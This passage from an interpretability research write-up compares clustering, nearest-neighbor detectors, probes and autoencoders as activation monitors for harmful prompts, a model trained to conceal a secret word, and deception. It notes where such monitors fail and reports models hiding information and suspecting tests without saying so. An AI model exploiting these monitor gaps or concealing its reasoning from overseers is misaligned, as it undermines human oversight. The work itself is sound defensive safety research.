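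Rumbelow tested exemplar regions on 1,176 harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks and 1,176 benign prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions. The method grouped the last-token activations without using the labels. Rumbelow measured the share of harmful prompts that were in regions containing no benign prompts. In the instruction-tuned models, this share was 99% for Gemma 2 2B and 100% for Llama 3.1 8B at the layers with the clearest separation. Before instruction tuning, it never exceeded 23% in Gemma, and in Llama it reached 53% in the middle layers before falling to 18% at the last layer.

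The two kinds of prompts came from different datasets, so differences in wording might explain some of the separation. However, a clustering method that used only words and word pairs put 27% of the harmful prompts in wholly harmful groups, far below 99%. The untuned models also separated the same prompts much less. A harder test would include benign prompts with alarming words, such as a question about storing fireworks safely.

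The regions also captured harmful requests that the models did not refuse. Of the harmful prompts that each model answered, 75 of 78 for Llama and 32 of 34 for Gemma were in a wholly harmful region. A monitor that reads activations might therefore detect some harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Rumbelow, and separately Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, report that interventions based on their findings changed whether models refused, which is evidence that the models use this information.

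### A concealed word

Rumbelow's other safety test used 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. For each version, Rumbelow collected activations from 500 transcripts of the hint game at the two formatting tokens that open the model's turn, so the sampled tokens could not contain the word. Rumbelow then ran the original model on the same transcripts and kept only the regions that contained activations from the trained version and none from the original.

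Rumbelow interpreted each region by ranking the vocabulary by each token's cosine similarity to the region's mean. In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one region had the secret word among its top four tokens. Two more versions had related words, such as "novels" for *book*. No region matched the secret word in the remaining two versions, *rock* and *salt*.

The count of 19 overstates what a real investigation would find, because Rumbelow used the known word to pick the best region from each list. An investigator who looked only at the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained version would have found the word in 13 of the 21 cases. In a separate test, giving a language model the top region's tokens improved its guesses for *gold*, *smile* and *moon*, but made them worse for *chair* and *flag*.

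The readout step is a nearest-neighbor search among vocabulary vectors, where Nielsen and colleagues found very strong hubs. A hub token could rank high for many unrelated regions and push the informative word down the list. Subtracting each token's average similarity to all regions would be a simple way to reduce this effect, though nobody seems to have tried it here.

### From purpose-built tests to unlabeled traffic

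These tests remove most of the difficulty that rarity causes, because the balanced set contains 1,176 harmful prompts and the model conceals something in every transcript of the word game.

Balancing harmful and benign prompts also helps with setting the distance threshold. Rumbelow set it so that 12% of pairs were closer than the threshold. When half of the prompts are harmful, about half of all pairs are mixed, with one harmful prompt and one benign. If mixed pairs tend to be far apart, the threshold falls among pairs of the same kind, which is ideal for separating harmful prompts from benign ones. With 8 harmful prompts in 10,000, only 0.16% of pairs are mixed, so the threshold depends almost entirely on how ordinary prompts differ from one another.

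The 8 prompts could still form a region, because the method doesn't need to fill neighbor lists. Several of the secret-word regions had only 5 or 10 activations from the trained model. But someone would have to notice the region. With about 15 prompts per region, as in the balanced set, 10,000 prompts would produce nearly 700 regions to read. In the word game, comparing the trained model with the original shortened the list. With ordinary traffic, an investigator could do this only if they suspected that a particular round of training introduced the behavior.

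Harmful requests are also easier to find than deception, since the harm is usually visible in the text, while a lie can be worded exactly like an honest mistake. Neither the tests on harmful prompts nor the word game shows that clustering can find deception that arises on its own in a few conversations.

### Detectors based on distance to neighbors

A monitor can also flag activations that are far from everything in a reference set, without grouping anything. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a common procedure. The investigator runs *n* reference inputs through the model, scales their vectors to length one and measures the distance from each to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. The investigator then sorts these distances from smallest to largest and uses the one at position *n*(1 − α) as the threshold, where α is the acceptable false-alarm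 rate. The monitor flags a new input if its *k*-th nearest neighbor is farther away than the threshold. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the same kind of score with cosine distance.

A behavior's rarity can help a detector that scores each example by the distance to its *k*th nearest neighbor. If the reference set contains 8 examples of the behavior and *k* is 15, the neighbors of a new example must include ordinary prompts, so the distance to the 15th can reveal the gap between the behavior and ordinary text. With *k* = 5, all the neighbors could be earlier examples of the behavior, which would make the new one look normal. A detector may therefore need a *k* larger than the number of examples, whereas a clustering graph needs a smaller *k* to avoid linking those examples to ordinary prompts.

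False alarms are the bigger problem. With α = 0.01, about 100 of 10,000 ordinary prompts will raise an alarm. Even if all 8 examples of the behavior also raise one, only about 7% of the alarms will be real.

Hubness affects which prompts make up the other 93%. In the earlier random-data example, points far from the center scored higher even when nothing else distinguished them, so antihubs would be overrepresented among the false alarms. A deceptive reply slightly closer to the center than usual could score below the threshold. Scaling vectors to length one reduces this bias in centered data, but activations with a large shared offset would need centering first.

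The corrections that help clustering could make a detector useless. After ten rounds of ICDM, every point in the tests by Salvy and colleagues had almost the same average distance to its neighbors. That average is close to what the detector measures, so a score based on fully corrected distances would contain almost no information. It would be safer to compare each score only with the scores of reference points at a similar distance from the mean.

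No published study appears to have examined hubs in such detectors on language-model activations. The closest recent evidence comes from Salvy and colleagues' study of image embeddings. Even in the least affected combination of images and encoder, 10% of the images were antihubs, compared with under 1% without hubness. They conclude that hubness makes the neighbor relationships behind distance-based scores less reliable. It is not known whether hubness changes the error rate of a safety monitor.

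### Methods that rely less on neighbors

An investigator who knows which behavior to look for can collect examples with and without it and use the difference between their average activations as a direction. This method detects weak signals far better than a neighbor graph does. In the earlier planting test, which used random normal data in 1,000 dimensions, a behavior had to shift activations by about 16 units before it reliably changed the neighbor lists. With a shift of only 5 units, 8 labeled examples and many ordinary activations, the estimated direction is noisy, with a cosine of about 0.41 to the true one. But new examples of the behavior still average two standard deviations above ordinary activations along the estimated direction, and a random new example scores higher than a random ordinary activation about 93% of the time.

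A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations, has the same strength. Both also share a weakness, since someone must already know what to label. The labeled examples may also differ in some other way, such as length or politeness, and the probe may detect that instead. *LatentQA* identifies another limit, that a probe usually outputs a single number or token, and instead trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that supervised methods of this kind can train only on activations whose contents researchers already know something about.

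Sparse autoencoders need neither labels nor neighbors, and they are trained on far more data than most clustering studies use. The one that Rumbelow used for comparison was trained on 4 billion activations, which would include 3.2 million examples of a property present on 8 of every 10,000 tokens. However, autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and capturing a rare property improves overall reconstruction very little. In the random normal example, a 16-unit shift on 8 of 10,000 activations adds about 0.02% to the total variance. This may be one reason the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered mostly common directions. Like probes, autoencoders need the random-weight controls from the previous section.

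Natural language autoencoders, a method from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, translate one activation at a time, so a behavior can be visible without seven similar cases. Anthropic's introduction to the method, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody can directly check what an activation encodes. A translation therefore counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance, so they could again miss a rare property.

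The method has already been useful in audits. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the translations suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The translations also indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, and this happened less often when the researchers made the test more realistic.

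The translations can contain false statements, though. For example, a translation might name a king the text never mentions when the text is about a dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighboring tokens.

The large laboratories now favor methods that start from a specific safety problem. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.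 Some of Anthropic's monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from reverse-engineering whole models to working on problems with direct safety value.

### Why continue to cluster?

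Labeled examples work better when an investigator can already describe the behavior. Clustering is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, or when a model has changed and the investigator wants to find out how. The secret-word test is a good example of a changed model, since comparing it with the original produced a list of new regions without anyone knowing the word.

Clustering can also support other methods, where errors may be easier to detect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey used clustering to improve a readout technique, which then identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Researchers can judge clusters used this way by whether they improve a measurable result, so it matters less whether every cluster is natural.

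Translations of activations may themselves need grouping, because nobody can read millions of them. Nielsen and Hansen found hubs in text embeddings, so an investigator who clusters embeddings of the translations would face hubs again.

Neighbor lists can also be useful without clustering. Suppose an investigator has found one of the 8 prompts, perhaps through a user's complaint, and reads its 15 nearest neighbors. Fifteen random prompts would include an average of 0.01 of the other 7, so a list with just one of them is about 95 times better than chance. At least 8 of the 15 will be other content, but a person can discard those in a few minutes, and can recognize and skip the hubs because they appear in so many other lists. Each new example provides another list to read. With enough examples, the investigator can estimate a direction and use it to search the rest of the traffic without neighbor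 lists.
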